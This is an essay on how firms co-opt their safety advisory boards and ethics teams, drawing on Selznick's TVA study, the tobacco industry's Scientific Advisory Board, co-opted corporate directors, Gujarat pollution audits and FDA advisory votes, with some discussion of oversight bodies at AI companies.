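# How firms co-opt their safety advisory boards and ethics teams

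## What co-optation is and which oversight bodies it can affect

Co-optation means taking critics or outside interests into an organisation's structure to avert a threat from them. An organisation may offer a critic a seat on a committee, a salaried post or a say in some part of its business. The critic gets a closer view of decisions and some hope of changing them. The organisation's leaders gain the critic's name, knowledge and cooperation, and have one fewer outside opponent. The American sociologist Philip Selznick introduced the idea in the late 1940s to explain the early history of a federal agency. Other scholars have since applied it to protest movements, governments and firms.

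Co-optation matters for firms because many of them appoint people to check the firm's conduct. An oversight body, in the broad sense, is any board, committee, trust, panel or team with that stated task. Manufacturers have joint safety committees, technology companies have ethics boards, and the companies that build advanced AI have safety teams, outside advisers and board committees. Members of these bodies are often people who would otherwise criticise the firm from outside. If the firm chooses them, pays them and decides what they see, they may end up protecting it more than checking it.

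### Selznick and the Tennessee Valley Authority

Selznick set out the idea of co-optation at length in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Congress had created the TVA in 1933 to build dams, sell electricity, control floods and improve farming in a poor southern river basin. Betz's *Philip Selznick* (1964) quotes his definition of co-optation as "absorbing new elements into the leadership or policy determining structure" of an organisation to head off dangers to its stability or survival. This covers more than buying off an opponent, because the newcomers join the part of the organisation that makes policy and may well change that policy.

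The new agency had good reason to seek allies. Private power companies wanted it out of the electricity business, and many people in the valley disliked a federal body that would buy up farms and flood them. The TVA also had no network of its own among farmers, but the land-grant colleges did. These state institutions, founded with gifts of federal land, taught agriculture and ran extension services, whose agents advised farmers county by county. The agents had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a powerful lobby in which better-off farmers predominated. The TVA chose to run most of its farm programme through the colleges rather than send its own staff to the farms and compete for influence. It made the fertiliser, and the colleges' agents organised the farms that tested it.

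The TVA's leaders described this as grass-roots democracy, but Selznick was skeptical. In a passage that Betz quotes, he wrote that the Authority had to adapt more to existing institutions "which have the power to smooth or block its way" than to the people in general. It was then convenient to treat those institutions as if they were the people.

Selznick called the arrangement with the colleges informal co-optation, in which an organisation under pressure from a particular centre of power gives that centre real influence over decisions, usually without saying so. Admitting it would have embarrassed the TVA, because a public agency is not supposed to hand its authority to one interest among many.

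In formal co-optation, by contrast, an organisation gives outsiders visible seats and titles because it wants legitimacy or a convenient way to reach the public it deals with. One of Selznick's examples from the valley was the local farmers' associations that helped to run the fertiliser trials. Their members met, voted, did a lot of routine work and shared responsibility for the programme, but the county agents kept control of the important decisions.

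The colleges and their allies gained a lot in return for their support. Staff in the TVA's own agricultural department took the colleges' side in internal disputes, and Selznick traced several policy changes to them. The TVA had first planned to buy wide strips of land around its reservoirs and keep them in public hands for conservation. The agriculturalists wanted that land left to private farmers, and the TVA cut back its purchases. It also backed the colleges against rival federal farm agencies. One rival, the Soil Conservation Service, worked through local conservation districts, which the TVA and the colleges declined to promote. The influence therefore ran both ways, as the TVA won protection in the valley but gave up part of its own conservation programme.

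Co-optation can happen without anyone planning it. Betz describes Selznick's account, in which ordinary daily decisions create precedents, alliances and personal loyalties that become commitments and prevent later changes of course. An agency that has relied on a partner for years cannot easily overrule it. Leaders considering cooperation with another institution should therefore ask, in Betz's words, "Cooperation for what and with whom and at what price?" Critics who are invited to cooperate can usefully ask the same question.

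In his later work on Communist parties, Selznick uses a similar word, co-option, to mean sitting leaders choosing new leaders from among people the party has already trained in its outlook. This keeps outsiders out, unlike co-optation, which brings them in. A company can do both at once, for instance by announcing a seat for an independent member and letting the chief executive pick who fills it.

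### Colignon's challenge

The main historical challenge to this account came in 1997 from Richard Colignon's *Power Plays*, a history of the TVA's creation and early years. Colignon objected that Selznick had taken the organisation as given and described it as adapting smoothly to its surroundings, with hardly any people in the story. Others had made similar complaints, and Betz mentions critics who accused Selznick of reifying organisations, that is, treating them as things with an identity and needs of their own.

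Colignon's book returned attention to the people involved in the TVA. According to Parker-Gwin's (1998) review in *Contemporary Sociology*, it describes two camps of New Dealers who disagreed about what the agency was for. Social planners, based at Columbia University, wanted a strong state and central economic planning. Antimonopolists, many of whom had studied under Felix Frankfurter at Harvard Law School, regarded big business as the enemy and favoured decentralisation and competition. Congress chose neither side, and the 1933 Act left the agency's goals and structure vague.

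The directors fought over what the Act had left open. Arthur Morgan, a planner, wanted to develop the natural resources of the whole basin for the general welfare. David Lilienthal, an antimonopolist, cared most about public electricity and was also fighting Wendell Willkie, president of the utility company Commonwealth and Southern, over who would sell power in the region and at what rates. Invention & Technology's *Crisis Behind The TVA* recounts that by 1938 the conflict threatened the agency, and Lilienthal took the dispute to Roosevelt. Roosevelt removed Morgan from the board, and the TVA later bought out Willkie's interests in Tennessee. Powerful allies in Congress and favourable Supreme Court decisions helped Lilienthal. Colignon argues that the TVA might have become a different institution if the allies or the rulings had been different.

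Selznick's central observation, that the TVA gave up some of its own policy in exchange for local support, can still be right despite this. Any suggestion that the exchange was bound to happen, or that "the organisation" made it, seems weaker. The third director, Harcourt Morgan (no relation to Arthur), had been president of the University of Tennessee, a land-grant institution. He took the lead on agriculture and, by Invention & Technology's account, avoided provoking the large landowners. The land-grant colleges therefore had an ally on the board from the start, and a different appointment might well have led to a different farm policy. Anyone who suspects co-optation at a company can look for a bargain between particular people, and for whoever appointed them.

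### Acceptance without gains

Selznick's definition leaves open whether the newcomers get anything out of it. William Gamson, another American sociologist, made that the heart of the matter in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). He collected the histories of 53 American groups, a large share of them trade unions, that challenged people in power between 1800 and 1945, and he recorded two things about how each challenge turned out. Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, gives the definitions. A group wins acceptance when its antagonists come to treat it as "a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests". It wins new advantages when the people on whose behalf it acts gain something during the challenge or in its aftermath. Together the two measures give four outcomes:

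| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Full response | Co-optation |
| Not accepted | Pre-emption | Collapse |

An employer co-opts a union when it invites the union's leaders to a monthly meeting but leaves wages unchanged. Raising wages to keep a union out, without ever speaking to it, is pre-emption.

Gamson uses the word more narrowly than Selznick does, in a sense close to formal co-optation. In his table, the land-grant colleges would count as a case of full response rather than co-optation, because the TVA accepted them as the spokesmen of the valley's farmers and they got the policies they wanted. The difference matters when people argue about whether a firm has co-opted its critics, because one side may mean that the critics got nothing and the other that they got something but gave something up in return.

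An oversight body's acceptance is easy to see, because the company publishes the members' names, gives them a title and thanks them for their work. Gains are harder to establish. A safety adviser hopes to change what the company does, such as by securing another round of tests, a product delay or a public warning. We can count that change as a gain only if we know what the company would have done without the adviser. For example, a company may delay a launch because the product is not selling in trials and then credit its ethics board.

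Gamson's own data are of limited help here. Giugni points out that Gamson made little use of the four outcomes in his statistics and mostly analysed acceptance and new advantages separately. Gamson's findings about what makes a challenge succeed are also disputed. He found that groups did better if they were centralised and bureaucratic, had a single demand, or avoided internal splits. Three later teams reanalysed his data with more advanced statistics and broadly agreed that a group's own characteristics mattered. But Jack Goldstone reanalysed the same data in 1980 and found that organisation and tactics made no difference and that success depended on the timing of nationwide crises. Critics also doubted whether the 53 cases were independent, since one group's success may have helped or hurt the next. The dispute is about why challengers win, so the table can still be used to sort outcomes.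 But if Goldstone is right, even a well-organised ethics team may get little until a crisis forces its employer to act.

Later writers have disagreed about how much co-optation benefits those who practise it. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields*, a 2021 chapter on Selznick's legacy, describes it as a pernicious method by which leaders invite others to share power while trying to preserve their existing power and look legitimate. John Kotter and Leonard Schlesinger, writing in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1979, listed co-optation among the ways to handle employees who resist a change. A manager gives one of the group's leaders, or someone the group respects, a prominent role in the change to get that person's endorsement rather than their advice.

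Co-optation can defeat its own purpose. Holdo and Bengtsson, in *Non-Cooptation as Strategy*, use the word much as Gamson did, to mean absorbing opponents without giving them new advantages. They observe that opponents who have visibly switched sides lose their credibility, and with it their political relevance. An elite that wanted them for their good name therefore loses the benefit it sought. Holdo and Bengtsson argue that such an elite does better to keep its partners independent, and that social movements and state institutions often deal with each other on these terms. A firm can likewise have a selfish reason to leave its overseers some freedom. That reason is only as strong as the public's ability to tell an independent overseer from a co-opted one. The same wish for a good name also encourages ethics washing, the use of ethics language or bodies to look responsible while conduct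 stays the same.

### Capture and plain failure

In co-optation, an organisation under threat brings its critics inside. This is easily confused with regulatory capture, in which a public agency comes to serve the industry it is meant to regulate. The economist George Stigler gave the best-known statement of capture in 1971, when he argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and have it run mainly for their own benefit. A captured agency is outside the firm and has legal powers, and the industry gains influence over it through lobbying, expertise or the prospect of jobs.

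Co-optation and capture can happen together. The TVA co-opted the land-grant colleges, but it is equally fair to say that the colleges captured the TVA's farm programme. Inside a company, the main risk is that the company will co-opt its overseers, because it usually wrote their mandate. A firm that staffs a new ethics office entirely with loyal managers has not co-opted anyone, because it has absorbed no critic, even if the office proves useless as a check.

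Co-optation also differs from plain failure, in which overseers are honest and independent but wrong, perhaps because they lack the time or skill for the task or use a test that misses the fault. The two can look the same from outside, because in both cases the safety committee raises no objection to a product that later harms people. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether better tests and more staff would have helped. They would help a committee that overlooked a danger, but would do little for one that saw the danger and kept quiet because its members wanted to be reappointed. Real cases are often mixed, since a firm that prefers not to hear bad news can also keep its safety staff few and busy.

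### Five kinds of oversight body

Five main kinds of oversight body monitor technology companies, including AI companies, and their powers differ greatly.

An internal team consists of employees who study the risks or ethics of the company's products. It can normally run tests, read plans and warn managers, who can overrule it.

An outside advisory board consists of part-time members such as academics, former officials or campaigners. It can make recommendations, but the firm does not have to follow them, and the board usually works from whatever material the firm provides.

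A committee of the board of directors is made up of directors, who have legal duties and vote on the company's affairs. It has the powers the full board delegates to it, which can include stop power, a formal right to prevent or halt a decision such as the release of an AI model.

A trust that holds special shares is separate from the board, and its shares typically let it choose some of the directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is one example. Such a trust does not manage the company, so it normally affects a particular product only through the directors it chose.

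An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company under a negotiated access agreement. The assessor can examine and report on the systems and records the agreement covers, but usually has no power to stop anything.

A body's place on this list is a poor guide to its influence. A team of engineers whom the chief executive trusts may change more decisions than a committee that never uses its veto. The answers to three questions are a better guide.

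What an oversight body can decide depends first on its formal written powers, which may allow it only to advise, or also to stop a release or replace a director. But a committee may have a great deal of formal power and hardly any effective power, which is formal power it can use without being overruled, replaced or dissolved for using it.

The members of an oversight body depend on whoever appoints them, can remove them, pays them, and controls the information they work from. They may also depend on whoever could offer them their next job. A body is independent if its members don't depend on the firm they oversee in any of these ways, and few bodies are fully independent. For example, a professor with a secure university post may still need the firm's permission to see a test result.

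Members who disagree with the firm may try to change it from within, which the economist Albert Hirschman called voice, or leave, which he called exit. Either may force a change, or the firm may carry on and find more agreeable replacements. Arthur Morgan, who chaired the TVA's board, took his objections to the public in 1938. Roosevelt dismissed him, and the two directors Morgan had accused stayed on.

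## What a firm gains from an oversight body, and what the body's approval proves

An oversight body takes money and staff time and sometimes delays a product, so a firm that sets one up usually expects something in return. A body that does its job can give the firm early warning of problems. Even one that doesn't can provide legitimacy, someone to share the blame, a reply to calls for regulation, and the silence of people who might otherwise criticise the firm.

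*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) gives an example of what an ethics board could add. An engineer finds a severe safety flaw in an AI model, but the research lead wants to release the model anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer tells the ethics board's members, and they tell the company's directors, who can overrule the research lead. Members can also read the company's own list of risks and point out what is missing. The firm can then fix the problem before it hurts anyone. For this to work, the engineer must trust the members, the members must understand the flaw, and the directors must be willing to act.

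Legitimacy is much easier to get. Most people can't test a product themselves, so they go by who vouches for it. When a firm announces a board of famous professors, it gains some of their credibility before the board has met. Schuett and colleagues note that "celebrities" add glamour to a board, which the company can use for public relations.

When something goes wrong with a product, managers can share the blame by telling a court or a journalist that independent experts reviewed it and raised no objection. They need a review on file to say this, but a hasty one works almost as well as a careful one. A careful review may even be worse for them, because it may include a written warning that they ignored.

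The firm can also point to the body when lawmakers propose new rules, saying that its experts are already working on the problem and asking for time to see what they achieve. The body needs a plausible mandate for this to work, but nobody has to follow its advice.

Outside experts who join an oversight body often have to sign a confidentiality agreement. The firm has a fair reason to ask for one, since it can't show trade secrets or dangerous research to people who might publish them. But a critic who used to write freely about the firm may now hesitate, because it is hard to prove that a criticism doesn't draw on confidential information. The firm benefits from this hesitation even if nobody there reads the critic's advice.

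A firm's engineers may hope an oversight body will give them early warning of problems, while the communications staff want something to announce. The benefits of publicity can also vanish quickly. In 2019, Google cancelled an outside AI council about a week after announcing it because employees objected to one of the members.

### The ethics-washing charge

Critics of technology companies say that many ethics bodies exist only for these easier gains. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, argues that such ethics washing helps companies quiet their critics and hold off new laws. The charge spread in the late 2010s, when technology companies answered a run of scandals with principles, ethics teams and advisory boards. Green cites an analysis of prominent statements of AI principles in which 2 dated from 2014 and 16 from 2018.

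The legal scholar Elettra Bietti gave the charge a fuller philosophical basis in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2021), which makes three arguments against company ethics work.

Bietti's first argument is that in-house ethics work does society little good, because the company pays for it and senior managers decide what to do with it. A board or an in-house philosopher can therefore adjust a product but can hardly challenge the business model. Her example is IBM's decision in June 2020 to stop selling general-purpose facial recognition software. Amazon and Microsoft soon made similar announcements. She attributes these decisions to political pressure after the death of George Floyd, and says IBM's internal ethics processes did not cause its decision.

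Bietti also argues that ethical inquiry loses much of its worth when the employer limits the questions. Suppose a facial recognition system identifies white people more accurately than black people. An ethics board may recommend correcting the error. But the police could use even a perfectly accurate system to harm black people, so the board should also ask whether anyone should sell the police such a system. If the members can't ask that, or choose not to, they aren't really doing moral philosophy. Bietti grants that many people take these jobs because they hope to do good, but puts little weight on their motives.

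Her third argument applies even to bodies that do some good. A company's ethics work may persuade the public that a disputed practice has become acceptable, which gives the company what Bietti calls a "legitimacy buffer". She applies this to Facebook's Oversight Board, a group of outside experts who rule on whether particular posts may stay up. She thinks the board helps shield Facebook from courts and legislators, and draws attention to individual posts and away from the algorithms that choose what people see. She quotes Javier Ruiz, who said that much of the debate about data ethics is really about how to avoid regulation.

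I find the argument about the public the most worrying of the three, in the sense that it requires no bad faith from anyone.

The effect on legislation is also hard to test, because nobody can observe what legislators would have done if Facebook had never set up its board. Bietti illustrates the effect but doesn't measure it, and her own facial recognition example counts against it, because outside pressure still influenced Microsoft in 2020 when the company had an AI ethics committee.

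Bietti concludes that many in-house ethics efforts, particularly on AI, are largely a façade. But she accepts that self-regulation sometimes works better than a public agency would, and that some companies probably do protect independent ethical work. She also criticises "ethics bashing", her term for dismissing moral philosophy itself because companies misuse the word "ethics".

### Whether a board founded for show can reduce risk

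A company's reasons for founding a board don't settle what the board will do. Members appointed for their famous names may still spot a hazard that the engineers missed. Schuett and colleagues give this reply some support, because they set motives mostly aside and ask which design choices would help a board to reduce risk. They group the choices under five headings:

- **Responsibilities.** Members might advise the directors, review model releases, help to assess risks, check how the company manages risk, interpret its ethics principles or receive reports from whistleblowers.
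- **Legal structure.** An external board is a separate legal entity with a contract, which makes it more independent. Employees on an internal board get information more easily, but senior managers can disband it.
- **Membership.** The company must decide who appoints and removes members, how many there are, what expertise they need, how much time they give and what they earn.
- **Decisions.** Voting rules matter more than they seem to. If a decision needs too large a majority, for example, the board may never object to anything. The company must also decide whether the board's decisions bind it.
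- **Resources.** Members need money, information and sometimes outside experts. A company that pays the board directly can use the money as leverage, so Schuett and colleagues prefer an indirect route, such as the trust that Meta funds several years in advance for its Oversight Board.

If a company sets up a board for publicity but gives it a binding contract, several years of funding and the right to choose its own new members, it can't easily take these back when the publicity fades. But the protection is limited, since a company that breaks the contract would at worst owe compensation. Members of a weaker board can still publish their views or resign in protest.

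Schuett and colleagues describe a board as an extra "layer of defense" that mostly supports or duplicates work done elsewhere in the company. They are unsure how much it would add where a company already assesses risks thoroughly, and they warn that other teams may take less care if they rely on the board. They argue from reasoning and examples and do not measure how much harm boards prevent. They also expect many companies to oppose a powerful board. A company that wants only the publicity has good reason to choose the weak version of each feature. A board founded for show can still reduce risk, but its weak design will probably make that difficult.

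### The tobacco industry's Scientific Advisory Board

The American tobacco industry benefited for decades from an advisory board whose members did real scientific work. By late 1953 several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. On 14 December the heads of the largest US tobacco companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the firm's head, John Hill, convinced them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it.

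The result was the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* recounts that Hill & Knowlton ran the committee for the industry from one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building. In January 1954 the companies published a "Frank Statement" in 448 newspapers, which reached an estimated 43 million people. They told readers there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, and promised to fund research and appoint an advisory board of scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry".

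Time reported that year that the committee had named seven prominent scientists and medical investigators, with the geneticist Clarence Cook Little as provisional chairman. Little also became the committee's scientific director. Another early member was William Rienhoff, whom newspapers called a famous lung cancer specialist. *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes* quotes him telling the Washington Post in late 1954 that he did "not believe that cigarette smoking has anything whatever to do with lung cancer". Rienhoff was an eminent doctor who already agreed with the industry, not a critic it had won over, so the board fits Selznick's idea of co-optation only in part.

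The board's main job was to recommend research grants. Little (1960), in *A Brief Review of the Smoking-Lung Cancer Theory*, said that he and his colleagues had placed about $3.5 million with independent scientists in six years. A press report of the period, *Tobacco industry group gives research grants*, gives a running total of 181 new grants and 197 renewals at about 90 medical schools, laboratories and hospitals.

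Much of this money went to questions other than whether cigarettes cause cancer. According to TobaccoTactics, the research areas Little named in 1959 were heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones, nervous strain and environmental factors. People on the industry's side noticed the pattern. In 1958 someone at the tobacco company Liggett & Myers wrote that almost all the projects the board supported had no direct relation to smoking and lung cancer. In 1963 the law firm Covington & Burling described most of the research as "not designed to specifically test the anti-cigarette theory".

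This could help the companies even if every scientist was honest. The board could choose a researcher's work on hormones on its merits, and the work could be excellent. The industry could then announce how much it had spent on research and add that the case against cigarettes remained unproven.

The companies later defended the board's independence in court. In *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*, a former scientific director of the Council for Tobacco Research (the committee's name from 1964) testified that he had never worked for a tobacco company. He said that board members rated the applications and that he chose which to fund on their advice. His account may well be accurate, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the board's work let the companies appear to be investigating cigarettes.

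By the end of the 1980s the board still had not publicly contradicted the industry's claim that the link between smoking and disease was unproven. Warner (1991), in *Tobacco industry scientific advisors*, asked its 13 members whether they believed that smoking causes lung cancer. Only four replied, despite repeated opportunities, and all four said yes. Two others had already said so in their professional publications. At least six members therefore disagreed with the industry while their board stayed silent. The views of the other seven are unknown, since people ignore surveys for many reasons. Warner contrasted the board's members with those of a similar body in Australia, who had taken a strong public stand against the industry's position.

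The scientists who received the grants were more forthcoming. In a separate survey, *What scientists funded by the tobacco industry believe about the hazards* (Cummings, Sciandra and colleagues, 1991) found that the vast majority thought smoking caused a wide range of serious, often fatal diseases. Time's *Smoke Gets In Their Eyes* reports that 93% "strongly believe" that smoking causes most lung cancer deaths. The industry replied that it sponsored studies without regard to their results. Even if that was true, smokers benefited little, because the companies kept denying what most of their grantees believed.

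How we judge a board member depends partly on when they served. Kessler (2006) ruled in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* that the companies had carried out a scheme to defraud consumers, and dated the scientific consensus on smoking and disease to 1964. A scientist who joined the board in 1954 could honestly have thought the question open, but a member who kept quiet in 1990 is much harder to excuse.

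### How much an approval should change your mind

A smoker had little reason to take comfort from the board's silence, because its members would probably have stayed silent whether cigarettes were safe or deadly. Similarly, a board's formal approval of a product is good evidence of safety only if the board would probably have refused an unsafe one.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact. The figures that follow are illustrative and describe no real board. Suppose that 80% of a firm's products are safe, and that a board approves 98% of the safe ones. Suppose also that it is lenient and approves 90% of the unsafe ones. The chance that an approved product is safe is then:

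(0.80 × 0.98) / (0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.784 / 0.964 ≈ 81%

The approval has raised the chance of safety by about one percentage point. If a stricter board approves only 30% of unsafe products, the same calculation gives 0.784 / 0.844, or about 93%. It may be easier to picture 1,000 products, of which 800 are safe and 200 are unsafe:

| | Lenient board | Strict board |
|---|---|---|
| Safe products approved | 784 | 784 |
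| Unsafe products approved | 180 | 60 |
| Chance that an approved product is safe | 81% | 93% |
| Products refused | 36 | 156 |
| Chance that a refused product is unsafe | 56% | 90% |

Both boards treat safe products identically, and a press release announcing an approval would look the same from either, so outsiders can start to tell them apart only by their refusals. The strict board refuses about 16% of the products it reviews and the lenient board about 4%. If each decision is independent, a lenient board has a 48% chance of approving 20 products in a row and a strict board only about a 3% chance, so a long unbroken record of approvals is a reason to trust the next approval less.

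A low refusal rate can also have an innocent explanation. If 99% of a firm's products were safe, even the strict board would refuse fewer than 3% of them. Managers may also withdraw or repair a product when they expect a refusal, and the refusal rate doesn't measure that benefit. A firm that knows outsiders are counting refusals could also raise the rate by submitting a few hopeless products.

Outsiders therefore need to know how many products the board reviewed, how many it refused or sent back for changes and why, and whether the firm released any of those anyway. They also need to know which approved products later turned out to be unsafe. A firm could publish most of this without revealing trade secrets, but Bietti noted in 2021 that Microsoft's AI ethics board did not disclose the reasons for its decisions.

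## How appointment, pay and personal ties weaken independence

A strict board refuses more products than a lenient one, so a firm's managers may well prefer a lenient one. If they choose and pay the members, they can get a lenient board without asking anyone to be lenient. Members may also withhold criticism to stay on good terms with their colleagues. Most research on these pressures covers company boards, pollution audits and drug regulation, where researchers can count dismissals, readings or votes.

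### Directors who joined under the chief executive

A company's board of directors has the job of supervising the chief executive and dismissing one who does badly. But chief executives usually have a say in who joins the board, and shareholders almost always elect the candidates the company puts forward. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, tested whether directors who arrive this way supervise less. Their main measure is the co-option ratio, the share of a board's members appointed after the current chief executive took office:

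co-option ratio = directors appointed since the chief executive took office / all directors

If five of a board's eight members joined under the current chief executive, the ratio is 0.625. It starts near 0 when a new chief executive takes over an existing board, and reaches 1 when the last of the earlier directors leaves. The average was 0.47 in the study's sample of American companies in the S&P 1500 share index from 1996 to 2010.

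Companies rarely admit to firing a chief executive, so Coles and colleagues counted any departure before the age of 60 as forced. Poor stock returns normally make such a departure more likely. The study's measure of that link fell from 1.33 to 0.48 when the co-opted share of the board rose one standard deviation above its average, or about three more co-opted directors on a board of ten. On a fully co-opted board it was 0.09. These figures show that departures depended less on returns, but not that co-opted boards dismiss fewer chief executives. In the main analysis, a higher co-opted share went with more early departures when a company's returns were ordinary.

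The same rise in the ratio went with 7% higher pay for the chief executive, or about $345,000 a year on average. The study found no sign that the chief executive's wealth also depended more on the share price, which might have justified the higher pay. Investment in buildings and equipment was about 3% higher, but this result is less certain because it disappeared when the researchers changed the statistical model to compare companies within an industry. They also couldn't tell whether the extra investment was bad for shareholders.

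Studies of this kind call directors independent if they neither work for the company nor have other significant ties to it. By that test, 69% of the average board was independent, but about half of those directors had joined under the current chief executive. Much like other co-opted directors, they were associated with weak supervision. Independent directors who had joined before the chief executive were associated with lower chief executive pay and a stronger link between the chief executive's performance and dismissal. The overall share of independent directors, which companies like to publish, explained very little.

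A retired executive with no contracts at the company may pass the formal independence test but still feel grateful to the person who offered the seat, or hope to keep it. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, a review of the field, adds that co-opted directors often come from the chief executive's own network and hold similar beliefs. The formal test also misses gradual change. In the sample, the share of independent directors stayed at around 69% however long a chief executive had served, while the co-option ratio kept rising. A chief executive can replace every independent director with another one without changing the published share.

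Good performance could explain some of these results, since a successful chief executive earns more, stays longer and outlasts the older directors. Coles and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by comparing each company with itself over time. They also used a rule change in 2002, when the two main US stock exchanges began to require a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short added new directors, who joined under the sitting chief executive, so a reform meant to strengthen boards also raised their co-option ratios. When the researchers used this forced rise to estimate the effects of co-option, they still found a clear effect on pay and a weaker one on dismissal, but they could no longer distinguish the effect on investment from zero. Other governance reforms came at about the same time, so the estimates depend on how well the researchers accounted for them.

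The ratio is a rough measure because it depends on when directors joined, not on who wanted them there. If an activist investor forces a hostile director onto the board, that director counts as co-opted, while an old friend of the chief executive who joined a year before the chief executive took office does not. The ratio is also of little use for a company whose founder still runs it, or for an advisory board that the current chief executive set up, because both score close to 1 from the start, however independent their members are. It is more useful for tracking changes in an established board.

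Co-opted boards may not always be bad for shareholders. *The bright side of co-opted boards* links them to more innovation, and suggests that managers take more risks on new ideas when they are less afraid of dismissal. Miah and Hasan (2025), in *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions*, link them to stronger takeover defences, higher pay and poor financial results, though the links are weaker at companies with better governance and more gender diversity. Both could be right, because a manager with a secure job can use the freedom well or badly. Shareholders share in the profits when a risk succeeds, but people whom an unsafe product might injure often don't, so they have more reason to want a board that will reject risky plans. None of these studies measured safety, so applying their findings to safety oversight is an inference.

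### Auditors whom the polluter pays

The best evidence on pay comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the High Court introduced pollution audits in 1996 for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired a private auditor to measure its air and water pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. The scheme had sensible safeguards on paper. For example, an audit firm could serve the same factory for only three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

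But the factory still chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor known for leniency could expect more work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimates that a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, but both auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. At that price, some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

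The researchers and the regulator tried out a different system on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half the factories at random, put them under new rules for two years, and left the rest under the old ones. The new rules changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor's fee came from a central pool. It was a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
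3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-checked some factories still audited under the old rules. For suspended particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in chimney smoke, auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, but the re-checks found 59% of the same factories above it. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention, but few of the re-check readings were.

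Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings under the old rules falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new rules cut that by about 80%. The study's figures also allow a rough estimate of how far a regulator could trust a report that a factory was within the limit, if we assume that auditors never reported a clean reading as a dirty one:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, by re-check | 56% | 62% |
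| Readings within the limit, by the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| Share of the auditors' "within the limit" readings that were false | 34% | 8% |

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firms reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so better auditors can't explain the whole improvement. The experiment suggests that many auditors can report honestly when it is in their financial interest, although earlier writers whom Duflo and colleagues cite had argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

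Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at factories under the old rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

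The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's electricity more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% when pollution was only slightly over the limit. The worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest report, and they cleaned up. Honest auditors would probably have achieved much less if they had reported only to the factory's owner.

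The experiment tested the four changes together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor who earns more but faces no checks can just keep the money, and one who faces checks but still needs factories to hire them has a reason to stay lenient. Reported pollution at the factories under the new rules jumped just when the bonuses began, which is some evidence that the bonuses had a separate effect, but the researchers didn't randomise that timing. The experiment also lasted only two years, and re-checkers might start to collude with auditors if the system ran for longer.

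One lesson for other overseers is that who controls their pay matters more than whether they are paid. Anthropic's trustees hold no equity in the company, and some embedded assessors work unpaid, but the Gujarat auditors became more honest even though they earned more under the new rules. The re-checks are harder to copy. A second laboratory can measure the same chimney ten days later, but no one can re-check an ethics board's opinion that a product is acceptable in a comparable way. Re-checks would work best for the parts of a safety review that someone else can repeat, such as a test of whether a model gives dangerous instructions.

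### Drug advisers with one client or several

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs, and some of those experts have financial ties to drug companies. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, studied 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast between 1997 and 2011. She asked whether members with ties to a drug's sponsor, the company seeking approval, were more likely to vote in its favor.

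Members whose only ties were to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. If a member without ties would vote for the sponsor 60% of the time, a member tied only to the sponsor would do so about 69% of the time. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds of members without ties, but this difference was not statistically significant.

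The effect was largest for members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone. Their odds of voting in the sponsor's favour were 4.97 times as high, which would raise the 60% to 88%. Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), a press release from the journal's publisher, adds that owning part of the sponsor or giving paid talks for it alone was also associated with favourable votes. Members who took speaking or similar fees from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to favour the sponsor than members with no ties.

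An adviser with one client may be less independent than an adviser with several, because offending that client would end all of the adviser's client income rather than, say, a fifth of it. If the other clients are the sponsor's competitors, they may also want its drug to fail, which can give the adviser opposing incentives.

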